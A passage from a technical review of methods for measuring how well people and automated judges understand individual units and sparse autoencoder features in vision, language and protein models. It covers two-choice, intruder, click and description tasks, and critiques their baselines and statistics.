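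The harder task could be unfair if a unit responds very strongly to wheels and moderately to cats. The references would then show only wheels, while a query from the 95th percentile might show a cat, and a judge couldn't work out the right answer from the references. Zimmermann and colleagues replied that this objection would apply if the activations had separate peaks, with a small cluster of very strong activations apart from the rest. They plotted the activations of 15 randomly chosen units and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, so they expected the harder queries to show the same kind of behaviour as the references.

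This reply is only partly convincing. The 15 units came from GoogLeNet, whereas the harder task used two other networks. More importantly, a single peak can have more than one cause, because activations for wheels and for cats can form one smooth curve if they vary widely and overlap. The objection also leaves out part of what the experiment found. If a unit responds most strongly to wheels and less strongly to cats, a judge who has learned only "wheels" doesn't understand the unit, even though that isn't the judge's fault.

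Rare features cause a different problem. Suppose a feature responds only to wheels, which appear in 3% of the photographs. A query from the 99th percentile will contain a wheel, but one from the 95th percentile won't, so at that level even a judge who understands the feature perfectly would have to guess. For an SAE feature that is exactly zero without wheels, both queries in the pair would have the same activation and neither answer would be correct. Experimenters who study such features should take the stronger query from several levels among the images that activate the feature, and the weaker one from images that don't. Reporting the accuracy at each level would show how far down the range people understand the feature.

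### Replacing the judge with a similarity model

Human answers are expensive. The 2023 study cost about $12,000 and covered only a small sample of units. The researchers published the answers so that others could develop an automatic substitute. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) proposed one called the machine interpretability score. It keeps the images and the two-choice task but replaces the human judge with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people.

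DreamSim compares each query with all nine references from each end, and the method averages the similarities. Call the strongly activating query q⁺ and the weakly activating one q⁻, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity of a query to a set of references, where E⁺ is the strongly activating set and E⁻ the weakly activating set. The method then computes

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

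The first bracket measures how much better the correct query fits the strongly activating references than the weakly activating ones, and the second does the same for the wrong query. A larger D means an easier choice. The S-shaped logistic function turns D into a probability of choosing correctly, and the unit's score is the average probability over 20 trials.

The parameter α controls how quickly the probability rises with D. Zimmermann and colleagues set it to 0.16 using 5% of the units with human scores. Their formula multiplies D by α, but they can't have computed their results that way. DreamSim's similarities can't exceed 1, so D can't exceed 4 and the probability couldn't exceed 0.65, yet they report scores of 0.99. Dividing D by 0.16 gives values in the right range.

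Suppose a motorcycle has an average similarity of 0.50 to the strongly activating references and 0.25 to the weakly activating ones, while a meadow has 0.22 and 0.32. The differences are 0.25 for the motorcycle and −0.10 for the meadow, so D is 0.25 − (−0.10) = 0.35. Dividing D by 0.16 and applying the logistic function gives a probability of about 0.90.

The machine scores closely match the human scores. Across 14 experimental conditions from the nine networks, the correlation between the average machine and human scores was 0.98. For individual units it was 0.80. Each unit's human score is noisy because it comes from only about 30 answers, and Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that this noise limits the achievable correlation to about 0.82. Two older similarity models did as well as DreamSim on the network averages but reached only 0.50 and 0.70 for individual units.

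A stronger test is whether the machine score can predict human answers not yet collected. Zimmermann and colleagues computed the score for untested units in GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring units in each network. The machine scores averaged 0.99 for the highest-scoring units and about 0.6 for the lowest-scoring ones. When 236 people then judged these units, the human scores were close to the predictions. Randomly chosen units scored between the two groups.

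After validating the score, they applied it to more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Using human judges would have cost over a billion dollars. Each network's average score fell between about 0.80 and 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. The nine-network study had been too small to show this pattern for photographs.

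However, the machine score has the same limits as the task it simulates. By default it uses queries from the extremes, so it describes only the extremes, although Zimmermann and colleagues also computed a version with the 2nd and 98th percentiles. The score can also be high just because the wrong query is easy to eliminate. Suppose the correct query is an odd-looking machine with a similarity of 0.30 to both sets of references. If the meadow scores 0.10 for the strongly activating references and 0.45 for the weakly activating ones, D is again 0.35 and the probability is again 0.90, but the whole difference comes from the meadow. A close match with human scores doesn't rule this out, because people can also choose by elimination.

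The score's behaviour during training is another reason for caution. A ResNet-50 scored above chance even before training, apparently because many of its units responded to colour. Its average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then declined as the network became more accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a high score may mean that the images that activate a unit most strongly look alike, which is more likely for a unit that responds to blue backgrounds than for one that responds to a concept with many visual forms.

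### Recent changes to the task

Some recent studies keep the two-choice format but change what the judge has to tell apart. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used the 2021 version with covered patches and found a vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than two older kinds of network. *AutoPsych* keeps the similarity model but gives it an odd-one-out task for both neurons and SAE features.

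Colin and colleagues abandoned the two-choice task in 2026, mainly because people can answer by ruling out the wrong image. They found that people score above 50% even when the strongly activating references carry almost no information about the feature, and that the size of this advantage differs between networks. A network could therefore get a higher score because its wrong answers are easier to rule out. Their replacement tasks ask people to click on the part of a new image where the feature is active, or to describe the feature in words, so there is no second image to eliminate. In *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) also ask people to predict where a feature will activate.

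## Asking people to find the example that does not belong

In an intruder trial, the judge sees several items that activate a feature, mixed with one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. With n items, the chance level is 1/n, or about 17% for six. Unlike a two-choice trial, an intruder trial has no reference examples, so the judge has to work out from the items themselves what most of them share. This makes a score harder to convert into d′ than a two-choice score. Researchers mostly use this task for words and short texts.

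### From topics to features

The task comes from research on topic models, programs that find themes in a collection of documents. Each topic assigns a probability to every word, and researchers used to look at the most probable words and decide whether they made sense together. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) turned this judgment into a test. Crowd workers saw a topic's five most probable words and one word that did not belong, called the intruder, in random order. Most people quickly spot "apple" among dog, cat, horse, pig and cow, but they can only guess when the words are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire. A topic's score was the proportion of its eight judges who picked the intruder.

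Researchers had mostly compared topic models by how well they predicted the words in unseen documents before Chang and colleagues tested how well people understood the topics from three kinds of model. The kind that generally predicted best had the topics people found hardest to understand.

Researchers should record which items people pick as well as how often they are right, because wrong answers can be informative. One topic's top words were committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight judges picked "taxis" as the intruder, although it was one of the topic's own words, so the topic scored at most 12.5%, which is below chance. When judges agree on the same wrong item, the topic probably has a clear theme and one stray word.

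Later studies applied the task to word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of a few hundred numbers. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, converted these lists into longer ones made up mostly of zeros. To test individual positions in the lists, called dimensions, they showed judges a dimension's four highest-ranked words and one intruder. In one trial, the words were "naval", "industrial", "technological", "marine" and the intruder, "identity". Three judges found the intruder 57% of the time with the original embeddings and 71% with the sparse ones. Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, produced sparse dimensions with a form of sparse autoencoder, and crowdworkers in a large intruder test again did better with these than with the originals.

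*Word Equations* (Templeton, 2020) found a much larger difference, with 31% for ordinary embeddings, 77% for Faruqui's method and 80% for a new one. The two results for ordinary embeddings, 57% and 31%, aren't comparable because Faruqui and colleagues tested the dimensions that varied most across words, while Templeton chose dimensions at random and used different embeddings.

Scores also depend on which items represent the topic or feature. *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content* (Airoldi and Bischof, 2012) found that people spotted the intruder 40% to 50% of the time when the lists showed the most frequent words from a standard topic model, and 70% to 80% of the time when they showed words from the paper's own model that were both frequent in the topic and rare in others. Part of the difference may come from overlap between topics. In the largest standard model,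 only about half of the words in the five-word lists were unique, so an intruder taken from another topic could easily have fitted in.

### A trial with text

Paulo and Belrose adapted the task to SAE features in a language model. They used short texts instead of single words because many features activate on several tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage. They built each trial as follows:

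1. Collect texts that activate the feature and divide them into ten groups, or deciles, by how strongly they activate it.
2. Pick a decile at random and draw four texts from it.
3. Draw an intruder from texts that activate other features but not this one.
4. Cut every text to 32 tokens and highlight the tokens that activate the feature. In the intruder, highlight randomly chosen tokens, matching the average number in the other texts.
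5. Shuffle the five texts and ask which is the intruder.

Here is an invented trial with shorter texts, in which bold type marks the highlighted words:

1. Applications must reach our office **by Friday** at noon.
2. Tenants may appeal **within thirty days** of the decision.
3. The **otter** slid off the rock **and** vanished **under** the ice.
4. Residents can comment on the plan **until the end of March**.
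5. Please return the signed form **before the 12th**.

The feature responds to deadlines, and text 3 is the intruder. As with an easy pair of images, someone with the wrong idea about the feature would probably still pick text 3, but a different intruder could reveal the mistake.

| Intruder | Found by a judge who thinks "official notices"? | "Dates and times"? | "Deadlines"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The otter slid off the rock. | yes | yes | yes |
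| The band last played here on Saturday. | yes | no | yes |
| The tenants received the decision thirty days ago. | no | no | yes |

### How to choose the intruder

Spotting a random intruder, like the otter, shows only that the judge can tell the feature's examples from unrelated material. The intruder may also stand out for reasons unrelated to the feature. Templeton took intruders at random from the bottom half of a dimension's ranking, and the words in one trial were beetle, insect, devote, bee and ants. "Devote" is the only word that doesn't refer to insects, but it is also the only verb.

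Taking the intruder from another feature's examples removes some of these accidental differences. Chang and colleagues required a word with a low probability in the topic being tested, so that it wouldn't fit, and a high probability in another topic, so that people wouldn't reject it just for being rare. Similarly, Faruqui and colleagues required a word in the bottom half of the dimension's ranking but in the top 10% of another's. However, the other topic may be closely related to the one being tested. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason the model that predicted best had low scores, because it is designed to capture correlations between topics.

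Paulo and Belrose use a similar but weaker rule. Their SAEs keep 32 features active on each token, so almost any text activates some other feature, and their intruders were probably close to randomly chosen texts.

An intruder matched in subject to the other examples, like the text about tenants who received a decision, gives the strongest evidence because it rules out a particular wrong idea about the feature. But someone first has to think of that idea and find a text that fits it without activating the feature. A practical compromise is to use ordinary intruders for most trials and add matched ones for features that score well.

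A high score with random intruders also doesn't prove that a feature has a single meaning. Suppose a feature responds equally often to deadlines and to recipes, and a trial contains two texts of each kind plus an unrelated text about an otter. The otter is still the odd one out, because each of the other texts has a match. If the trial instead contains three deadlines and one recipe, the judge has to guess between the recipe and the otter. Averaged over all possible draws, a judge who always picks a text unlike any other would be right 75% of the time. Even with three equally common meanings, the figure would be 56%.

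### Results for SAE features

Paulo and Belrose tested 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2, a small language model, and did the human trials themselves. Their accuracy averaged 65% overall and 78% in the highest deciles of activation. Strongly activating examples are thus easier to recognise, as in the two-choice task with images, but people could still often find the intruder when activations were weaker. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

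The judges had designed the task and knew how they had made the intruders, so the average is a better guide to what experts can do than to what most people can. The scores for single features are also rough, because most features had only 10 to 20 human trials. With 15 trials and a true accuracy of 65%, the standard error is 12 percentage points, so a feature could easily end up in the wrong group.

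Paulo and Belrose gave the same task to Claude Sonnet 3.5, a language model. The rank correlation between its scores and the human ones was 0.85, close to the correlation between two human judges on a smaller set of features. This is good evidence that the model and the people found the same features easy, though the people usually scored higher. Both could also have relied on the same shortcut, as with the similarity model for images.

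They also used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to test whether the strength of an activation is meaningful. All five texts activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different decile of activation strength than the other four. If a feature is either on or off, the deciles should look alike and accuracy should stay near 20%, the rate expected from guessing. Llama was right 51% of the time when the intruder came from the lowest decile and the other texts from the highest. When the other four texts were weak examples, it never did better than guessing, and it was right about 13% of the time when the intruder was a strong one. Perhaps the strong example looked like the clearest member of the group. Running the same trials with human judges would show whether people can perceive differences in strength.

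### Highlights that give the answer away

In the trial about deadlines, someone who couldn't read English could still find the intruder, because the highlights form a single phrase in each of the other texts but are scattered in the text about the otter. Paulo and Belrose matched the number of highlighted tokens but not their arrangement, so a judge could sometimes succeed by choosing the text whose highlights looked arbitrary. They didn't measure how much this helped.

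Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a clue of this kind in Boltz-1, a model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Each item in their trials was a stretch of 33 amino acids, centred on the point where a feature was most active. When they placed the intruder's highlights at random, picking the stretch whose central amino acid wasn't highlighted identified the intruder 80.4% of the time. When they instead copied the highlight pattern from another of the feature's own examples onto the intruder, the accuracy of a rule based on position alone fell to 20.4%, almost exactly chance.

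The 80.4% figure doesn't apply to texts, because the rule relied on the centre of each stretch. But it shows that the placement of highlights alone can produce a score well above the human average of 65% in the text study. With texts, copying the pattern of highlights might not be enough, since the copy could cover half of one phrase and half of the next. It may be better to highlight the words that activate the feature the intruder came from, and to choose an intruder with a similar number and spacing of highlights, so that every text looks like a real example of some feature.

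Smaller clues can remain after such a correction. The judge in the protein study was right 48% of the time when the intruder had the most unusual number of highlights, compared with 32% otherwise. Jedryszek and Crook also found that in 5.8% of trials, some part of the intruder did activate the feature. This hardly affected their average, but an experimenter can easily check for it in advance.

### Setting a cutoff

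Researchers often want to count the interpretable features, which requires a cutoff. Jedryszek and Crook set theirs at an accuracy of 0.5, where chance was 0.2, and ran between 24 and 54 trials per feature. Their only judge was a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the arithmetic would be the same for human judges.

Of the 141 features tested, 17 reached the cutoff and 61 scored significantly above chance (p < 0.05). The same answers could therefore support a claim that 12% of the features are interpretable or that 43% are.

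The significance test is much easier to pass because the judge only has to do better than guessing. With 42 trials, the median in this study, 14 correct answers are enough, so a feature can pass even though the judge is wrong two-thirds of the time.

Testing many features also means that some will pass by luck. The table shows how many we would expect to pass if the judge guessed on every trial. The figures for the 0.5 cutoff are based on 24 trials per feature, which gives each feature about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

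| Features tested | Pass by luck at p < 0.05 | Pass by luck at 0.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 141 | up to 7 | 0.1 |
| 2,048 (the whole dictionary) | up to 102 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | up to 50,000 | about 1,000 |

Luck can't explain most of the 61 features that passed the significance test, so the main problem there is how few correct answers a feature needed to pass. In a dictionary of a million features, though, about a thousand that the judge didn't understand at all would pass even the stricter cutoff. One remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of features tested. With 24 trials per feature, passing would then take 13 correct answers in a study of 141 features, 15 in a study of 2,048 and 18 in a study of a million.

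Features just below a cutoff can also pass by chance. If the judge's true accuracy on a feature is 40%, the feature has a 21% chance of scoring at least 50% in 24 trials. The scores of the features that pass are therefore too high on average, and researchers should retest those features with new trials before reporting how well people understand them.

A strict cutoff can't make up for easy intruders. Jedryszek and Crook wrote a rule based only on which amino acids were highlighted, and it was right in 36.3% of trials, slightly more often than the language model (34.3%). Of the 17 features that passed the cutoff with the language model as judge, 16 also passed with this rule. In 150 trials, the intruder's most common highlighted amino acid matched that of the other items, and the model was right in only 15.3% of these, no better than guessing. Passing the cutoff mostly meant that a feature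 tended to highlight a particular amino acid, and wasn't evidence that the judge had recognised anything about the amino acid's role in the protein.

A low score can be misleading too. In an early version of the study, the judge scored 17% on 20 features known to respond to particular amino acids. The cause was a limit on the length of its answers, and raising the limit brought the score to 97%. Human studies should likewise include some features whose meaning is known, so researchers can tell a hard feature from a badly designed task.

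### When automated scores and people disagree

In topic modelling, researchers replaced most human tests with automated coherence scores because these had correlated with human judgments of older models. One common score, NPMI, measures how much more often a topic's top words appear near each other in a large collection of text than they would by chance. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed 40 papers on newer topic models based on neural networks and found that none included a systematic human evaluation.

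They then compared two of the newer models with an older one. A neural model called D-VAE had clearly the best NPMI score. Human judges found the intruder about 70% to 80% of the time for all three models. D-VAE did somewhat better than the others on this task, but the older model did better when people rated the topics. Hoyle and colleagues also drew random sets of 50 topics and compared them as if they came from different models. Depending on the automated score and the texts, between 30% and 48% of the significant differences in that score did not appear in the human intruder results.

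One reason is that NPMI favours specialised topics. Participants knew most of the words in over 90% of cases for the other two models, but in only 70% for D-VAE. When Hoyle and colleagues excluded answers from people who didn't know the words, D-VAE's intruder score rose substantially. In other cases, people knew the words but not the context. One topic included bedroom, bath, taxes, market and broker, which makes sense for property listings in the *New York Times*, but only 23% of participants found the intruder, compared with 17% by chance. A low score may therefore mean that judges lack the background to see a real pattern. Showing whole passages, as some SAE studies do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it for features that respond to computer code or medical notes.

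Hoyle and colleagues calculated that comparing models reliably takes at least 15 judges per topic, nearly twice as many as Chang and colleagues used.

Automated scores can also rank topic models differently from tests with people who know the subject. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, applied six topic models to articles on the philosophy of science and recruited philosophy students as judges. The researchers chose intruders that were about as common as the topic's own words, so that the students couldn't identify them by their rarity. The students were least accurate at finding intruders in topics from Top2Vec (69%), which had the highest automated coherence, and most accurate with BERTopic (90%), which had the second-lowest.

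Some of that difference could have come from the choice of intruders, because judges were slightly less accurate when the intruder was similar in meaning to the topic's words (a correlation of −0.145). Correcting for this lowered BERTopic's score by only 1.35 percentage points and did not change the ranking. There were only five judges, and the margins of error for individual models are wide, but a 21-point gap is hard to attribute to imprecision alone.

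A coherence score measures how words occur together, whereas the language model in Paulo and Belrose's study did the same trials as the people. That may be why the model's scores matched people's scores so much better. But the comparison covers only 56 features from one small model. Coherence scores also looked reliable until researchers applied them to new kinds of topic model, so the automated intruder task needs new human checks when the features or the type of text change.

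Prouteau and colleagues also introduced a task called topic word mixing, which tests whether people can tell two topics apart. The judge sees eight words and says whether they come from one topic or two. In half of the trials they are the top eight words of one topic, and in the other half they are the top four words from each of two similar topics. Four of the words are in bold. In the mixed trials these four all come from the same topic, so the judge doesn't have to work out the grouping. Top2Vec did best on this task despite coming last on the intruder task. Its topics were apparently distinct, even though people had trouble seeing what the words in each one had in common.

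A version with SAE features could show judges eight texts and ask whether they came from one feature or two. This would test whether people can distinguish neighbouring features in a large dictionary. It could also identify the feature that responds to both deadlines and recipes, because judges would repeatedly answer "two" when all eight texts came from that one feature.

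## Asking people to point to the feature or describe it

The click and description tasks that Colin and colleagues introduced in 2026 don't offer a set of options, so judges can't answer by elimination. In both tasks, judges first see a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature is active. In the click task, they then click where they think the feature is active in a new photograph. If the feature responds to wheels and the photograph shows a bus, someone who thinks the feature means "vehicles" might click on the middle of the bus and miss the wheels. Clicking can therefore expose mistakes that easy two-choice trials don't, but only when the wrong idea leads to a click in a different place. On a photograph of a single tyre, "wheels" and "round shapes" lead to the same click.

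The task also can't show whether a judge would expect the feature in images that don't contain it, because the researchers chose features that mattered to each photograph's classification.

Colin and colleagues recruited about 440 people online and paid each of them $2.95 for 10 to 13 minutes, which comes to about $1,300 before the platform's fees. After exclusions, they analysed about 13,400 answers from 377 people, 228 of whom did the click task, or about 40 per model. Each combination of a feature and a photograph received only about one click, which is too few to judge single features. For the description task, the researchers chose about 300 features per model, spread evenly across the range of click scores, and collected 4,470 descriptions, or two to three per feature.

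### From a click to a score

The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new image. They made the heatmaps with RISE, which repeatedly covers random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. They blurred each heatmap so the score depended on a small region instead of a single pixel.

Let c be the percentile of the clicked point, meaning the fraction of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher. Let p be the percentile of the heatmap's mean value. The score, s, is

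s = 0.5 × c/p, if c is less than p

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (c − p)/(1 − p), otherwise

A click on the hottest point scores 1, a click on a point with the mean value scores 0.5, and a click on the coldest point scores about 0. If the mean lies at the 70th percentile and the click at the 91st, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.21/0.30 = 0.85.

The formula includes the percentile of the mean because features differ in how concentrated they are. If a feature is active in one small spot, most pixels have values near zero and the spot pulls the mean well above them, perhaps to the 80th percentile. If the activity is spread over the image, the mean is usually closer to the 50th percentile. Colin and colleagues wanted a score of 0.5, which they call the chance level, to mean the same thing in both cases.

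However, 0.5 is usually not what a person would score by guessing. Suppose someone clicks on a random pixel when the mean is at the 70th percentile. There is a 70% chance of landing below the mean, where scores average 0.25, and a 30% chance of landing above it, where they average 0.75. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.40. In general, it is

0.25p + 0.75(1 − p) = 0.75 − 0.5p

A random click scores 0.5 on average only if the mean is at the 50th percentile, and the average falls to 0.30 if the mean is at the 90th. An early version of the paper claims that a random click averages 0.5 no matter how concentrated the feature is. A later version omits that sentence but still uses 0.5 as the chance score.

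The error makes the stated chance level too high for concentrated features, so the finding that people did better than random clicking still holds. But the true chance level also differs between models, because random clicks would score lower on a model with concentrated features than on one with diffuse features. The supervised models generally had more concentrated features, so subtracting each model's chance score would probably widen their lead. Averaging 0.75 − 0.5p over each model's heatmaps would be enough to check this.

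### Clicking on the centre

People who don't understand a feature will probably click on the main object rather than at random, and photographers tend to place the main object near the centre. Researchers who evaluate heatmaps know this problem from the "pointing game", in which a heatmap counts as correct if its hottest point falls on the right object. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016), a baseline that always pointed at the centre of the image was right 69.5% of the time on one collection of photographs but only 27.7% on another.

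Colin and colleagues took their photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) played the pointing game on ImageNet in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They found that pointing at the centre of the image was surprisingly accurate, so they made the game harder.

Colin and colleagues don't report what a click on the centre would score. This omission matters more than the error about random clicks because it could shift the comparison between models in either direction. If one model's features tend to be on the main object and another's in the background, people would score higher on the first model without understanding its features any better. The centre-click baseline would take almost no work to add, since the heatmaps already exist. A stricter baseline would score each click against the heatmap of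 a different feature on the same photograph, which would show how much of the score comes from knowing where features in general tend to be.

### How a description gets a score

Free-text descriptions have no answer key. Colin and colleagues scored them in two ways, which they call plausibility and agreement.

Plausibility measures how well a description fits the images. The researchers cut a small square from each of the nine reference photographs, centred on the hottest point of its heatmap and covering about a fifth of the image. They used CLIP, which converts images and texts into lists of numbers so that an image and a suitable caption get similar lists. The score is the average cosine similarity between the description's list and those of the nine squares. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, but CLIP's values for images and text are much lower. The scores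 ranged from about 0.13 to 0.35, and a description paired with images from a different feature averaged 0.19.

The researchers used squares because a whole photograph often fits the name of its main object as well as a more precise description. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" both scored 0.312 with whole photographs. With squares, the longer description scored 0.290 and the shorter one 0.261.

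Agreement measures how similar different judges' descriptions are after a language model has converted them into lists of numbers. It doesn't depend on an image model, but judges can agree on a wrong answer. If three people look at nine photographs of vehicles and all write "vehicles", agreement is high even if the feature responds to wheels.

Plausibility has a similar weakness. The nine squares come from the photographs the judge has just seen, so a description can fit all nine and still be wrong about new images. If every square shows a wheel on a vehicle, "part of a vehicle" may score nearly as well as "wheel". The click task at least requires the judge to apply an idea to a new photograph.

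### Results for six models

Colin and colleagues compared two vision transformers trained on labelled images with four foundation models, which are large models trained for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. All the models were about the same size except ViT-S, one of the two trained on labelled images. Click scores are out of 100.

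| Model | Training | Different features in the click task | Median click score | Median plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | supervised | 1,305 | 86.0 | 0.273 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | supervised | 1,012 | 80.3 | 0.274 |
| CLIP | foundation | 545 | 79.7 | 0.266 |
| DINOv3 | foundation | 1,018 | 79.6 | 0.260 |
| SigLIP | foundation | 896 | 71.4 | 0.253 |
| DINOv2 | foundation | 1,119 | 71.0 | 0.259 |

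All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on both measures (p < 0.001). The plausibility scale is narrow, so small differences on it matter. ViT-B scored 0.083 above the average for mismatched descriptions and SigLIP 0.063, so SigLIP's margin is about a quarter smaller. The smaller supervised model did well on descriptions, but its click score was less than a point above those of CLIP and DINOv3. The click results are therefore better evidence about ViT-B than about supervised models in general.

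Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may have learned "superhuman" features, which are useful to the model but hard for people to understand. Alternatively, the test may have favoured the supervised models, because the researchers chose features by their importance for sorting images into named categories, the task those models had learned. A foundation model may have understandable features for depth, layout or style that rarely rank among the top three for that task. Repeating the study with features chosen at random, or for their importance to another task, would help to separate the two explanations.

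Training an SAE twice can also produce different features, so the researchers trained a second one for each model. Between 50% and 84% of the original features had a close match in the second SAE. Using only those features changed each model's median click score by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than all four foundation models.

### Checking the heatmaps

The click score measures how well people predict a RISE heatmap, which only estimates what activates the feature. Participants also learned about each feature from RISE heatmaps, so some of their success may come from learning what these heatmaps look like.

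To test how much the results depended on RISE, Colin and colleagues made new heatmaps with a different method, HSIC. They treated the hottest point of each HSIC heatmap as a participant's click and scored it against the RISE heatmap. The median score for each model was between 89 and 95, so the two methods largely located the features in the same places. These scores also provide a benchmark for the participants, who came fairly close to it for ViT-B but fell well short for DINOv2 and SigLIP.

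The researchers also scored the participants' original clicks against the HSIC heatmaps. Every model's score fell, by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B stayed first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped from second to fourth, behind DINOv3 and CLIP. Colin and colleagues conclude that the main pattern isn't specific to RISE. That is true of ViT-B's leads over DINOv2 and SigLIP, which were still about 9 and 16 points respectively. But a lead of 1.4 points is weak evidence that people understand ViT-B's features better than DINOv3's, and the HSIC scores don't support ranking both supervised models above all the foundation models.

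### Checking the image-text model

CLIP scored the descriptions in a comparison that included CLIP's own features, and the scoring model was the same size as the CLIP model being tested. The scoring model might have given high scores to descriptions of features that it represents well.

Colin and colleagues therefore scored all 4,470 descriptions again with six other image-text models. The new scores had correlations of 0.70 to 0.91 with the original ones. All seven scoring models, including SigLIP itself, put the two supervised models in the top two places and SigLIP last, which is good evidence against a simple bias towards the scoring model itself. CLIP, though, dropped from third with the original scorer to fifth with BLIP. Changing the size of the squares didn't change the ranking.

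These checks can't rule out a bias that all seven scoring models share. Image-text models learn from captions, which name objects more often than they describe textures or arrangements, so they may score "wheel" higher than an equally accurate phrase such as "dark curved edge against a light background". Colin and colleagues argue that using one scorer for every model keeps the scorer's biases constant across models. But if supervised models have more features that match common nouns, the same scorer will still favour them. Asking people to choose which of several descriptions fits a new image would be a useful check, at least for a sample of features.

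### What six models can show about the causes

Colin and colleagues also looked at which model properties went with higher scores. Models with more concentrated features had higher click scores (a correlation of 0.91) and higher plausibility (0.99). So did models that grouped images into broad categories as people do, for example by treating a buffalo as more like a spider than like grass (0.84 and 0.85). Click scores did not correlate significantly with accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs (−0.48).

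The paper labels these as Spearman correlations, which use only the order of the models, but they appear to be Pearson correlations. With six models and no ties, the five highest possible Spearman values are 1, 0.94, 0.89, 0.83 and 0.77, so 0.84, 0.91 and 0.99 can't occur. For broad categories, the published figures give a Pearson correlation of 0.84 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.77 (p ≈ 0.10). If DINOv3 were just ahead of CLIP instead of 0.1 points behind, the Spearman correlation would be 0.60.

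Six models are too few to settle much either way. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.84 runs from about 0.09 to 0.98. For the correlation with classification accuracy, it runs from about −0.93 to 0.54. The data are compatible with both a strong trade-off and a moderate positive relationship, so they don't show that the paper is right to conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability. The paper also reports more than 30 correlations of this kind, so a few could easily be significant by chance. Concentrated features and human-like categories may also occur together, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two with so few models.

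The link with concentration makes sense, because a small bright area gives people something definite to look for. But the researchers used the same heatmap method to measure concentration and to score the clicks, so the two measures aren't fully independent. The even stronger correlation with plausibility is partly reassuring, since CLIP, not a heatmap, produced those scores. However, the heatmaps determined where to cut the squares, and a square is more likely to contain whatever activates the feature when the heatmap is concentrated.

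A shorter paper that Colin and colleagues presented at the 2026 Conference on Cognitive Computational Neuroscience also reports that judgments about broad categories predict click scores, while judgments about fine-grained categories don't. The scores and test statistics are the same as in the longer paper, so the analysis uses the same clicks and isn't a replication.

An experiment that changes a model is more informative than a comparison of six existing ones. Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026), in *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, used the click task to compare DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on human judgments of which images look alike. With 119 participants across three models, the median score was 71.2 for the original and 86.8 for the altered version. The altered version's features were also visibly more concentrated. However, the extra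 training lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 84% to 77%.

Those judgments were of the fine-grained kind that didn't predict click scores across the six models. The two results are compatible, because the six models agreed with people on 83% to 88% of fine-grained judgments, which left little variation to correlate with click scores. The altered version agreed on 95.5%. Fine-grained similarity may therefore matter, or the extra training may have helped mainly by making features more concentrated.

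The same study included DINOv3, which scored 78.1. Colin and colleagues analysed the answers with a mixed-effects model and found that the seven-point gap between DINOv2 and DINOv3 was not significant. The six-model comparison used simpler tests that don't account for differences between participants and between images, so its very small p-values may overstate how certain the smaller gaps are.

### Testing descriptions of language-model features

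Researchers also use descriptions to study features in language models, but they usually test each description by giving it to a second judge, who must use it to predict which new texts activate the feature. This is a harder test than fitting the original examples, because a description that is too broad or too narrow should lead to wrong predictions.

People can describe features and score the descriptions, but using another language model is much cheaper. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports that describing and scoring 540 features cost about $50. The scoring used two tasks. In detection, the judge reads a description and a text and decides whether any token in the text activates the feature. In fuzzing, some of the tokens are highlighted, and the judge decides whether those tokens fit the description. Fuzzing is closer to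 the click task because it tests whether the judge can identify where in the text the feature is active.

Testing on new texts isn't enough if the texts are too easy. An earlier method had GPT-4 predict a neuron's activations from a description and compared the predictions with the real activations. According to the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), more than 1,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL had high-scoring descriptions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined 300 of the top-scoring ones. On average, only 64% of the inputs that fitted a description activated the neuron, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the inputs that activated it. These results were almost uncorrelated with the GPT-4 scores (a correlation of −0.1).

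One cause is the use of random texts, which have the same weakness as random intruders. The GPT-4 score used five texts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron activates only for "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Random texts rarely mention 2001, so the description will usually get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong.

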